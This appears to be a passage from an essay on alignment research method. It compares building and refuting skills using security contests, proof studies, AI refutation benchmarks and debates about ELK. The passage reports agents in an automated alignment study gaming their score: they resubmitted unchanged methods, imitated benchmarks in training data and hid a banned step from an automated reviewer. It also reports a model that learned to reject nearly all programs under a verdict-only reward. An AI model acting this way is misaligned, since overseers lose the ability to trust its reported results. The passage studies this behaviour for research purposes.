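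Suppose, for example, that a sample has equal numbers of newcomers and experienced researchers. Within each group, scores for building and refuting are uncorrelated, but the experienced researchers average two standard deviations higher on both. Across the whole sample, the correlation is 0.5. Building and refuting could therefore look like one ability when an organisation tests everyone who applies, and like two when it compares people already on its staff. Both results would be correct, but a manager deciding which researchers should propose schemes and which should attack them needs the result for existing staff.

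### From students to alignment researchers

It is hard to know how much of this applies to experts. Sternberg's group dropped the two tasks most like evaluating an alignment proposal, reviewing research reports and making editorial decisions, because they were too advanced for undergraduates. The remaining tests use ideas that people can state in a sentence and judge in seconds, while an alignment proposal may take hours to understand and have parts that interact. Training could also remove some of the students' weaknesses, or make people better at one task than the other.

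The findings on how people treat their own ideas seem more likely to apply to researchers than the exact correlations do, since researchers also get attached to their work. But the participants who did best on Trouche's logic problems were the most likely to notice the switch and be excluded from the analysis, so the experiment provides the least evidence about the people who most resemble researchers. Justin Berg's study of creators and managers helps because it tested professionals, and security contests and mathematics provide records of experts finding flaws that nobody planted.

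## When the same people both build and break, who does well?

In security contests and mathematics courses, researchers have scored the same people or teams on tasks that resemble building and tasks that resemble breaking. These tasks are closer to alignment research than thinking of uses for a brick is, because they require specialist knowledge and a flaw in a program or a proof isn't a matter of taste.

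### A contest with a builder's prize and a breaker's prize

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a programming contest with three rounds of about two weeks each. Most entrants had just finished a series of online cybersecurity courses, and they averaged about ten years of programming experience.

In the first round, teams write a program to a published specification that includes security goals. In one contest, teams had to write programs for a cash machine and a bank that exchange messages over a network where an attacker can read, change and insert messages. In the second round, teams get the source code of every program that passed the organisers' tests and look for bugs. In the third, builders fix their bugs, and the fixes show which reports describe the same mistake. Building and breaking earn separate scores and prizes.

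Breakers have to submit a test that a computer can run. For an ordinary bug, the contest software runs the test on the target program and on a reference program, called the oracle, and accepts the bug only if the oracle passes and the target fails.

Security flaws need a more elaborate test. Suppose an account holds $100 and the breaker tells the cash machine to withdraw $20. The breaker can't read the encrypted message to the bank, but can record it and send it again. If the bank doesn't check for repeated messages, it deducts another $20, leaving $60. The oracle makes the same withdrawal with no attacker on the network and ends with $80, and the difference between the two balances proves that the attack worked.

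A security flaw of this kind earns four times as many points as an ordinary bug, and teams that find the same bug split its points. A team therefore does best by finding serious flaws that other teams miss.

In an extended paper also titled *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019) added a third contest, in which teams built a database with several users. Both papers compared breaking teams that had also built a qualifying program with those that had not.

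| | 2016 analysis | 2019 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking teams | 108 | 141 |
| Built a qualifying program | 93 | 115 |
| Tried to build one and failed | 12 | 18 |
| Never tried | 3 | 8 |
| Extra security bugs found by successful builders | 5.4 (p = 0.012) | 4.0 (p = 0.045) |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.2 to 9.6 | 0.1 to 7.9 |
| Extra points in the overall breaking score | 1,534 (p = 0.127) | 1,260 (p = 0.119) |

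Successful builders found more security bugs in both analyses, but their advantage in the overall score, which also counts ordinary bugs, wasn't statistically significant. The first interval follows from Ruef and colleagues' standard error.

This finding is less certain than its p-values make it look. The second analysis includes the 108 teams from the first, so it isn't an independent replication. Adding 33 new teams lowered the estimate, so the new teams probably showed a smaller advantage. In both papers, the researchers tried every combination of their chosen factors and presented only the best model, which tends to make p-values too small. The comparison also depends on the few teams that didn't build successfully, 15 in the first analysis and 26 in the second.

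The advantage is also small compared with the differences between teams. In the 2019 figures, after accounting for team size and the choice of contest, having built a program explains about 3% of the remaining variation in security bugs found. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17, close to the 0.13 in laboratory studies of producing and judging ideas. The 0.17 probably understates the relationship between building and breaking, because it treats the best program and one that barely qualified as the same.

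### Why did the builders find more?

Ruef and colleagues find it intuitive that building a system would give a team insight into how similar systems fail. A later analysis of the contests, *Understanding security mistakes developers make* (2020), suggests that this insight might be an understanding of security concepts. It covered 94 programs and 866 successful attacks on them, and found that 78% of the programs had a flaw that came from misunderstanding a security concept, while 21% had one that came from a simple slip. A team that knows why messages need protection against repeats can protect its own program and check whether its rivals protected theirs.

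But a team could have had this knowledge before the contest. Ruef and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that the 12 teams that tried to build and failed may have been weaker programmers. The researchers considered years of experience and the number of programming languages a team knew, but their final model of security bugs included neither. Teams could still have differed in ability, since someone can program for ten years without becoming very good at it.

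Builders had also spent two weeks with the specification, so they knew its awkward cases, and they had a working program on which to rehearse an attack. This should help most with ordinary bugs, which are places where a program departs from the specification. Familiarity may have mattered even though the builders' advantage was significant only for security bugs. If the breaking scores use the same scale as the building scores, a security flaw is worth at most 100 points and an ordinary bug 25. The 5.4 extra security bugs in the first analysis would then account for at most 540 of the builders' 1,534 extra points, and the rest would amount to about 40 ordinary bugs. The overall estimate is too imprecise to rely on, but we would expect a result like this if builders knew the specification better or were better programmers in general.

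They may also have tried harder. Students on the online course passed once they reached a minimum score, and a team that gave up on building might not have spent long on breaking either.

Random assignment could separate these explanations. Some teams would build a program while others spent the same two weeks studying the specification and someone else's finished program. Then every team would look for flaws in other programs. If the builders still found more flaws, the experience of building would probably be why.

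Even that wouldn't show whether the best builders are the best breakers. Both analyses used only whether a team had qualified, not its building score, to predict its success at breaking. The scores are also for whole teams, which typically had two or three members, so one person could have done most of the building and another most of the breaking.

Each extra team member was associated with about 1.2 more security bugs found, but in the first analysis larger teams didn't write better programs. This is probably because, as Ruef and colleagues explain, several people can search different parts of the code at once, while writing a program together takes coordination. So the result probably isn't a sign of two separate abilities, though it looks like one by the test of different predictors.

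Michael Hicks, who co-wrote both papers, says in UMIACS's *Paper on Build It, Break It, Fix It Competition Sheds Light* that companies often imagine handing security to experts who had no part in building the system. He thinks this may not be the most effective approach, because builders have insights that other people lack. But the contest's breakers were attacking other teams' programs. Trouche and colleagues found that people judge an argument less critically when they think it is their own, and the same could be true of code. The contest results fit better with having a program attacked by someone who has built a similar one but not that one.

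### Writing proofs and judging them

Suppose somebody claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, starting from 0. A mathematics student could try to prove this, judge somebody else's proof, or look for a counterexample.

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but checking those values doesn't prove that it does so for larger numbers. A student who keeps trying values in order will find a counterexample at n = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. A student who tries to prove the claim might find one faster. A proof has to explain why nothing divides the result, but when n is 41, all three terms are divisible by 41. The formula then gives 1,763, or 41 × 43. In this case, trying to build a proof leads directly to a refutation that takes a few seconds to check.

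The mathematics educators Annie and John Selden argued that constructing proofs is inseparable from being able to validate them, that is, to judge whether a purported proof is correct. A proof gives its author little reason to believe a theorem if they can't tell whether it works.

Neuhaus-Eckhardt, Sommerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Proof comprehension, proof validation, & proof construction*, tested whether constructing, understanding and validating proofs are one skill. They gave 153 mathematics undergraduates tasks in all three activities and compared five statistical models of the scores. One model had a single overall skill, and another had a separate skill for each activity. The best-fitting model had two skills, one for constructing proofs and one for both understanding and validating them. The two were highly related, but the researchers concluded that they were separate.

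As in Sternberg's experiments, the task formats could explain some of the separation, because students write their own argument in one task and start from someone else's in the other.

Constructing and validating proofs seem to be more closely related than producing and judging ideas are in laboratory studies, perhaps because both proof tasks draw on the same knowledge. Sommerhoff, Kollar and Ufer (2025), in *Undergraduate students’ mathematical proof skills*, tested 64 first-year students and found that knowledge of mathematics, especially of its concepts, was crucial for both tasks. General resources, which did not depend on mathematical knowledge, made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for that knowledge. With only 64 students, they could easily have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that a student who doesn't understand limits will struggle both to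 write a proof about them and to find the mistake in one.

The two skills can still change separately. *Supporting Mathematical Argumentation and Proof Skills* reports on a three-day course for 45 students, which taught two groups the same material in different orders. The students judged four purported proofs before the course and four afterwards, and wrote their own proofs each time. All scores run from 0 to 1.

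| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judging proofs, first group | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Judging proofs, second group | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Writing proofs, first group | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Writing proofs, second group | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Both groups became better at judging proofs and slightly worse at writing them. The course probably didn't make anyone worse at writing, since the problems were different the second time and may have been harder. Some of the improvement in judging could likewise come from easier examples. The study had no comparison group that skipped the course, so it can't rule out either explanation. But if writing and judging proofs were a single skill, a course that improved one should have improved the other.

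In alignment terms, validating a proof is checking. None of these three studies measured how well the same students could find counterexamples, which is the task closest to refuting. Milena Damrau's doctoral dissertation comes closer. She studied whether first-year students understand that a general mathematical statement covers every case, and how this relates to reading and constructing proofs. A student who understands this knows that a true theorem has no counterexamples, but might still be unable to find one for a false claim. So the studies in mathematics education offer decent evidence that building and checking are separate but related skills, and very little evidence about refuting.

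### Learning to break before designing

Cryptographers have traditionally held that people should learn to break ciphers before designing them. In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Bruce Schneier (1998) advised amateurs who wanted to design ciphers to start by breaking other people's. His main reason was that anyone can invent a cipher that they can't break themselves. A designer's failure to break their own cipher therefore tells other people almost nothing unless the designer is known to be good at breaking ciphers.

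The formula for proposals that survive criticism shows how much the designer's skill matters. Suppose 1% of new ciphers are sound. If the designer is a beginner who would notice a flaw 5% of the time, failing to find one raises the chance that the cipher is sound from 1% to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 1.05%.

If the designer would notice a flaw 90% of the time, it rises to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 9%.

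Even the expert's cipher is probably unsound, so other people still need to spend years attacking it. But the expert will have thrown away nine out of ten bad ciphers before anyone else has to look at them.

Schneier also wrote, in his 1998 announcement of a self-study course, that the only way to learn to break ciphers is to break "algorithm after algorithm", inventing new techniques and adapting old ones. He added that reading about other people's attacks helps but is no substitute. *Self-Study Course in Block Cipher Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2000) organises published attacks so that students can practise on them, because there was no standard textbook and students had no way of knowing which problems suited their level.

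This is a practitioner's opinion, not an experimental result. Schneier had designed and broken ciphers, and his reasoning about untested designs is hard to dispute. His claim about learning is less certain, because even if all successful cryptographers learned by breaking ciphers, there may be other or faster ways to learn. He also doesn't claim that being good at breaking is enough to make someone a good designer, which Ruef and colleagues warn against assuming.

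### Distinct skills that support each other

Schneier thinks breaking prepares people to build, and the contest results suggest building may also prepare them to break. Both could be true even if the two abilities are quite different. Suppose two weeks of building would help any team find four more security bugs. Every team that built something would then be better at breaking, but the best builders among them could still be mediocre breakers. An organisation might therefore have good reason to let its researchers practise both roles but assign the important work in each role to different people.

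This benefit is harder to get in alignment, because people usually can't test a claimed break by running it. Across the three contests, breakers submitted 32,246 test cases and the oracle accepted 14,010, or 43%. Some of the rejected cases may have been badly written tests of real bugs, but without the oracle, somebody would have had to argue about each one, as ARC's judges had to do for every ELK entry.

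The contest avoided claims that a test couldn't settle. In the cash-machine problem, breakers couldn't report that a program froze, because an attacker who controls the network can also cause a freeze by dropping messages. Most counterexamples in alignment are claims that a test can't settle. For example, the random-seed reporter defeats a scheme only if people agree that training could produce it.

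Builders also lose a way to check their own work. A contest team knew its program worked, at least in ordinary use, because it passed the tests, so any insight the team gained came from a working design. ELK entrants had no equivalent test. Someone who spends two weeks on a training scheme may learn a lot about how such schemes fail, or may misunderstand the problem the whole time, and would have to rely on other researchers to tell which.

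## Do AI models propose and refute equally well?

Researchers can give one AI model thousands of problems to solve and thousands of wrong solutions to refute. In programming, software can check both kinds of answer. Testing the same model on both tasks avoids a weakness of the programming contests, where the teams that had built a program may also have been better programmers or tried harder.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), an early comparison of this kind, compared a model's average answer with the best of several answers, chosen either by the model's own scores or by how serious a flaw its critiques had found. On a few simple tasks, such as addition, choosing by critiques gave better answers than choosing by scores, but a human had checked which critiques were valid.

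### Breaking faulty programs

REFUTE, a benchmark from early 2025, gives a model a programming problem and an incorrect program. The model has to find an input that makes the program give a wrong answer. Suppose the problem is to fill a bag that holds 9 kg with the most valuable items, and the program always takes whichever item is worth most per kilogram and still fits. A model could refute it with three items, one of 5 kg worth $50 and two of 4.5 kg worth $40 each. The program takes the $50 item, which leaves no room for either of the others, but the two $40 items would have fit together and been worth $80.

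Software verifies this counterexample much as it did in the programming contests. It checks that the input obeys the problem's rules, for instance that no item has a negative weight, and then compares the program's answer of 50 with the answer of 80 from a program known to be correct. This check doesn't require anyone to agree with the model's explanation of what went wrong.

The best model at the time refuted fewer than 9% of the incorrect programs, though it could solve far more of the problems from scratch. We would expect the reverse if criticizing a solution were always easier than producing one.

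Those scores are now out of date. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 2,125 faulty programs. Most came from UOJ-Bench, which *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced to test how well models write, break and repair programs. UOJ-Bench was built from real submissions to a programming website. Nearly half of the 2,125 programs had passed the website's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. Deng and colleagues added 600 faulty programs and 300 correct ones, written by people and AI models for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). Models had to decide whether each program was correct and, for most rejections, give an input that broke it.

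| Model | Faulty programs broken, all sets | Faulty programs broken, hard USACO set | Correct verdicts, hard USACO set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, no tools | 16% | 22% | 65% |
| The same model, able to run code | 41% | 46% | 65% |
| The same model, able to run code, after training | 63% | 79% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 76% | 88% | 82% |
| Highest-scoring model, no tools | 82% | 92% | 91% |

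The best models clearly no longer fail most refutation tasks. The programs differ from REFUTE's, though, so the scores don't measure progress exactly. The scores also can't show whether the gap has closed, because that would require knowing each model's success rate at solving the same problems.

They do show that refuting faulty programs differs from recognising correct ones. Two thirds of the programs in the hard USACO set were faulty, so rejecting every program would be right 67% of the time. Before training, Qwen was right slightly less often, yet when it could run code it found real counterexamples to nearly half of the faulty programs.

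Claude Opus 4.8 had a milder version of the same problem. It gave about 111 wrong verdicts on a set of 420 faulty programs and 210 correct ones. It broke 368 of the faulty programs, so it wrongly accepted at most 52. It must therefore have rejected at least 59 correct programs, or roughly 28% of them. In programming this does little harm, because a false counterexample fails as soon as somebody runs it, but alignment researchers usually have no such test.

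### Practice at refuting

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen to judge whether programs were correct, using 20,000 examples. Their first reward depended only on whether the verdict was right. Because 85% of the programs were faulty, the model could do well by rejecting nearly all of them. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and it almost stopped running tests.

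For faulty programs, the final reward gave 0.05 out of 1 for the right verdict and 0.75 for an input that broke the program. The remaining 0.20 was for naming the type of failure and for intermediate steps such as producing a legal input. Training with this reward raised the share of faulty programs that the model broke from 41% to 63%. So training helped a lot, but only when it rewarded the refutation itself.

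*Learning to Disprove* (2026) reports a similar result in mathematics. It describes training models to find a counterexample to a claim and then prove the counterexample correct in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs. The trained system succeeded on its first attempt 49.8% of the time, compared with 25.4% for the best existing model tested.

A better refuter can also help a builder. Deng and colleagues had the trained Qwen model review programs that other models were revising. With its reviews, GPT-OSS-120B reached an expected score of 385 on the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics problems, above the gold-medal threshold of 361. With feedback from the official judging system instead, it reached 335. In a separate test on USACO problems, a written diagnosis of the fault usually led to better revisions than the input that broke the program. This fits how Christiano repairs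 schemes, which starts from what a failure story depends on.

### Agents that propose alignment methods

Progress on some alignment problems can also be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten such problems, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training, after which the agents saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

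Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1 the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If a model starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7, the method has closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents couldn't neglect any benchmark. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

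The agents raised scores on all ten failures, and their leading method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In a smaller test, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. They closed 65% of the gap in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

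For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen's team then implemented. On each of the seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers who proposed ideas never saw a score and couldn't revise them. The lack of feedback probably mattered a lot. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

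The agents also had about 150 scored attempts per failure, while the researchers had about four ideas. If both groups' scores came from the same bell curve and every attempt were independent, the best of 150 would average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four only 1.0. The agents' attempts weren't independent, since they built on each other's results, but their best score would have had an advantage even if their ideas were no better. Some of that advantage is measurement noise, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.

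Summaries can make the difference between the agents and human researchers look larger than it was. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. On the same page, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was 20% ahead of the best human proposal, which implies that that proposal closed more than 60% of the gap.

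The agents mostly refined known ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs without one. The initial idea seems to have mattered little with this many attempts and a score after each.

### Why the score matters

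The agents built methods and relied mostly on benchmarks to evaluate them. An agent could drop a method because it scored badly, without working out why it failed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can build methods when someone else has provided a way to evaluate them, but almost no evidence of how well models refute proposals.

Chen and colleagues contrast their ten failures with ELK, where success is hard to measure. An agent could try 150 reporters for the SmartVault without the direct translator ever scoring higher than the human simulator.

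Agents can also exploit a score that measures something useful. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents tried to imitate the benchmark in the training data or hide a banned step from the automated reviewer. Chen's team reported none of the methods from these attempts, but people could catch the cheating partly because the rules defined exactly what counted as cheating.

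### Refuting definitions

Philosophers sometimes play a game much like builder and breaker. One person defines a concept, another looks for a counterexample, and the first tries to repair the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had AI models play both parts for 20 concepts, including friend, game and sandwich. One definition of a game was an activity done for fun. The model's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game, and everyone who rated it accepted it. But when a definition required neighbours to live close together, the model offered a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away. The raters rejected this because two miles can be close in the countryside.

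Five raters with philosophical training judged 60 counterexamples written by Claude Opus 4.5 and accepted 32% of them on average. The same model accepted 60% of them. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a human rater and the model, the model accepted a counterexample that the human rejected.

The raters often disagreed with each other too, and the model agreed with their majority about as well as they agreed among themselves. So the model's judgment of which counterexamples were better wasn't unusual, but it accepted weaker ones than the raters did. A builder who relied on its verdicts would keep repairing sound definitions.

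Something similar seems to have happened in longer games between three other models. Over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but accuracy stopped improving after the second round. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. These ratings came from Claude Opus 4.5, which was more lenient than people, so the true shares may be lower. The prompts asked for a counterexample in every round, even when the model had no good one, and the repairs tended to add special cases. This resembles Turner's complaint that the builder-breaker game pushes people towards contorted proposals.

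### Judging critiques of alignment arguments

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge criticism on subjects without settled answers, including AI safety. Experts read a short argument and rated critiques of it for qualities such as correctness, strength and how central the attacked point was. They could often agree that an objection worked without agreeing on who was right overall.

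One argument tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts gave this critique almost no credit, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. They gave nearly full marks to a critique of the second premise, which assumes that her moral beliefs are true. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the critique of the first premise 0.9 out of 1 for strength.

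Newer models do better. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combines a larger version of this test, containing 1,461 critiques, with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. On a scale where random guessing scores 0, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Even an ideal model would probably score only about 91, because the experts' ratings are noisy. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will approach the limit on judging critiques in about a year.

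These models mostly check critiques that somebody else has written, and the index doesn't yet score them on writing new ones. The dataset alone can't measure this. Many of its model-written critiques are weak, but Cooper's team chose some of them because AI judges disagreed about them or rated them too highly, so they aren't a fair sample of what models can write.

Training also improves this kind of judgement. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training a small Qwen model on a few hundred expert ratings. On critiques it hadn't seen, the trained model closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement was in scoring weak critiques. In one test set, the untrained model gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the very weak critiques written by models and 10% of those written by people. After training, it scored none of them that high.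 The improvement remained when the critiques were reworded, so the model hadn't simply memorised their wording, though it may still have relied on other superficial clues.

### From models to people

REFUTE's result shows that refuting was harder than solving for the model tested, but not whether the best solvers are also the best refuters. Newer and larger models tend to do better at most of these tests, which may reflect a shared ability. However, models differ enormously in size and training, and this could make two unrelated skills appear related, as in the mixed group of newcomers and experienced researchers.

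The gap could also come from unequal amounts of practice. Developers can automatically reward a model for solving programming problems, and they have probably done this much more than they have rewarded it for breaking programs. When Deng and colleagues rewarded counterexamples directly, the same model quickly became much better at finding them. A person who had solved thousands of problems but never tried to break a solution might have the same gap, and might close it just as quickly.

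The gap suggests that these models can learn to solve problems without becoming equally able to refute solutions. People may transfer just as little skill between the two tasks, or they may transfer more, since they learn from far fewer examples and can't rely as much on having seen similar problems before.

Models allow a cleaner test of transfer than people do, because researchers can start with identical copies. They could train one copy to solve problems and another to break solutions, using the same amount of computing power for each, then test both copies on both tasks. If each copy improved only at its own task, the two skills would be largely separate in that model. That result would be a reason to run a similar experiment with people, but it couldn't replace that experiment.

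## How do alignment researchers judge novelty and promise when no test can settle the matter?

Funders have no test for whether an alignment proposal that nobody has shown to fail deserves a year of somebody's work, whereas software can confirm that an input breaks a program. Researchers still have to choose among proposals, and some of their disagreements come from judging them in different ways.

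### How hard is it to break?

In the ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged a scheme largely by how much work it made for the breaker, and partly by how promising and how new it was. A proposal counted as new if ARC hadn't considered the idea before, even if others in the field had. ARC's researchers could judge this from memory, whereas checking whether an idea was new to the field would have taken a search through years of papers and forum posts. A proposal could win a smaller prize without being new to ARC, because ARC also wanted to support people who understood the problem well enough to contribute.

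The advantage of this method is that each verdict comes with a reason, a counterexample that the entrant can read and dispute. But the verdict also depends on when a proposal is submitted. When the contest opened, ARC took counterexamples to earlier proposals by Dalrymple and three other people and added them to the list that new entries had to survive. Anyone who independently came up with Dalrymple's scheme a week later would not have qualified, although the scheme was just as promising as before.

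ARC's opinions about whole approaches also affected its verdicts. It warned entrants that it would apply a higher standard to schemes that evaluated only a model's behaviour.

### Does it address the hard part?

A plan can survive every counterexample on a list and still be useless if the list leaves out the main difficulty. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) went through about a dozen research plans and asked whether each one, if it achieved everything its author hoped, would solve the problem that Soares expects to be fatal.

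He calls this problem the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point an AI's capabilities will start generalising far beyond its training, but whatever made it behave well in training will not generalise with them. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but people became far more capable, largely through culture, and then invented birth control. In the companion essay *A central AI alignment problem*, he adds that working out how to aim an advanced AI at anything looks harder to him than working out where to aim it.

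One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI pursue even a simple physical goal, such as turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Truthfulness is harder to specify than diamond, because it depends on what the AI communicates and what its operators believe. He concludes that the plan assumes a solution to the problem he is worried about.

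He has two main objections to ELK. The predictor might gain abilities by some route other than the gradual training that keeps the reporter up to date, or its concepts might change so much that the reporter could no longer interpret them. A reporter that did keep up would itself have to be very capable, and somebody would have to keep it honest.

By contrast, Soares welcomes John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions. Wentworth suspects that concepts have a common, fairly objective structure, which people could use to understand an AI's concepts. Soares doubts this hypothesis and doesn't expect the research to succeed, but he thinks success would solve a big part of the problem. Someone who judged each plan only by its chance of meeting its own goals might rank Wentworth's well below the others.

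Asking whether a proposal addresses the hard part of alignment can save a researcher from spending years on the wrong problem, but the person judging the proposal has to understand it. Soares warned readers that in his dialogues he was arguing with imaginary versions of real people, and that he had shown the text to only a few of them. The truthful AI paper has an appendix on alignment, and its main author replied that the paper had never offered truthfulness as a way around the central difficulties, and had predicted that work on truthfulness would run into many of them. Wentworth said he spent little time on what Soares had described. His actual work was closer to an ambitious form of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

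Rohin Shah, another of the researchers Soares criticised, made a more basic objection. He agreed with Soares that his own plans did little about a sharp left turn, but he doesn't think they need to, because he thinks one is unlikely. He therefore works on the situations he does expect.

### How concrete does an objection have to be?

Christiano replied that Soares hadn't described the problem precisely enough for anyone to check a plan against it. ARC's researchers write down specific ways an AI's abilities might generalise far beyond training. For example, the AI might have a causal model of the world that stays accurate in new situations, reason through longer chains of deduction than it did in training, or keep learning by trial and error after deployment. They then ask whether a given alignment scheme would still work in each case, and add any failures to their list of problems. Christiano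 hadn't found a case that looked fatal to ARC's approach, and he asked for one.

Wentworth objected that ARC's method fails if the hard part is finding a faithful, concrete statement of the problem. He thinks researchers notice similar obstacles across strategies well before they can describe them exactly, and should mostly ignore strategies that don't tackle those obstacles. He compared Christiano's position to claiming to have no idea whether an updated COVID vaccine works until a large clinical trial has finished.

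Christiano answered that he was asking for examples, not formal definitions. He argued that if an obstacle keeps turning up, somebody should be able to show how it causes at least one specific plan to fail. He compared ARC to a cryptographer who blocks a known way of intercepting messages while a sceptic complains that the real problem is that security is hard. He also said that existing plans fail for more basic reasons, so nobody could have identified the sharp left turn from a pattern of failures.

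Christiano's demand seems reasonable when someone cites an obstacle to dismiss a particular plan, because a vague enough objection counts against every plan. It is less convincing as a rule for choosing what to work on, because a researcher who has watched ten plans fail may have good reason to doubt the eleventh without being able to explain why. But other people can't check that intuition, and in this case two very experienced researchers had opposite intuitions.

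### Ranking proposals by how much risk they remove

An ELK entrant who later reviewed ARC's report questioned its worst-case standard. The entrant thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of misalignment than to reject any that has a known counterexample. ARC might estimate that a scheme improves the chance of getting the direct translator by 2%. The entrant also asked what ARC would do if it expected very advanced AI within two years and still had no worst-case solution. Someone with a ranking could at least use the best scheme available.

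A ranking would also make Shah's disagreement with Soares easier to see. Suppose a plan to improve human oversight has a 50% chance of working if there is no sharp left turn, and no chance if there is one. A more speculative plan has a 10% chance either way. If s is the probability of a sharp left turn, the oversight plan works with probability 0.5 × (1 − s).

| Probability of a sharp left turn | Oversight plan works | Speculative plan works |
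|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 10% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 10% |

Richard Ngo, whom Soares had criticised along with Shah, put his credence in Soares's view at perhaps 20%. At that credence, the oversight plan is four times as likely to work as the speculative one, but at 95% it is only a quarter as likely. Under the worst-case standard, the oversight plan fails in every row if the rules allow a sharp left turn at all.

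Nobody knows the inputs to this method. The choice between these two plans depends on s, which is at least as hard to judge as the plans are. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes a similar point using the AI researcher Chris Olah's scale of difficulty. At the easy end, developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can readily detect. The essay's author expects them to manage that, but argues that alignment could still be much harder. A plan that looks excellent at the easy end may be worthless if the problem is harder.

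Ranking plans one at a time also ignores the value of having different ones. Soares would start to think the odds were favourable if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated plans, even if he doubted each of them as much as he doubts Wentworth's. If each plan had a 2% chance and they succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

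If the plans all depended on the same assumption and succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 2%. So a funder who already supports several similar plans might do better to add a less promising one of a different kind.

### Testing a smaller version

Another approach is to make a version of the problem small enough to test. Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues built a benchmark from pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures, the expression always matches the word, so a classifier could get every label right by using either. In some of the unlabelled pictures they don't match, as when a smiling face has "SAD" written on it. The algorithm has to detect that two rules fit the labels and keep both as candidates for what people wanted.

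ELK has the same kind of ambiguity, since the direct translator and the human simulator agree on every labelled case. Unlike in ELK, Armstrong's team knows both rules in advance and can see whether the algorithm has found them.

Armstrong told Soares that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could on this problem, perhaps temporarily, and that practical experiments had already improved his team's theory. Soares thought getting an AI to ask about ambiguous cases was worth doing, but couldn't see how it would help anyone aim a highly capable AI at a chosen goal. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit Soares's essay, expected little overlap between making an image classifier cautious and making advanced AI safe, and compared the two tasks to building a safe bridge and building a safe lift. Armstrong's colleague Rebecca Gorman answered that researchers have to scale the problem down to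 something they can study now, and hoped some methods would generalise. Armstrong later added that asking people about ambiguous pictures was only a minor part of the method.

Running the benchmark again wouldn't settle this argument, because the two sides disagree about what a good score would show.

ARC instead uses formal special cases to make counterexamples precise. Besides Bayes nets, these include a model that makes deductions from premises supplied by a neural network. One failure is enough to reject a scheme, but a success shows only that the scheme works in that case. Small tests are therefore better for eliminating proposals than for choosing among those that pass.

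### What is left to argument

Carlsmith thinks people are fairly good at evaluating science because they can use experiments and formal methods such as proof. Progress tends to be harder where these are weak. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and physicists struggle to resolve debates about theories that make no testable predictions.

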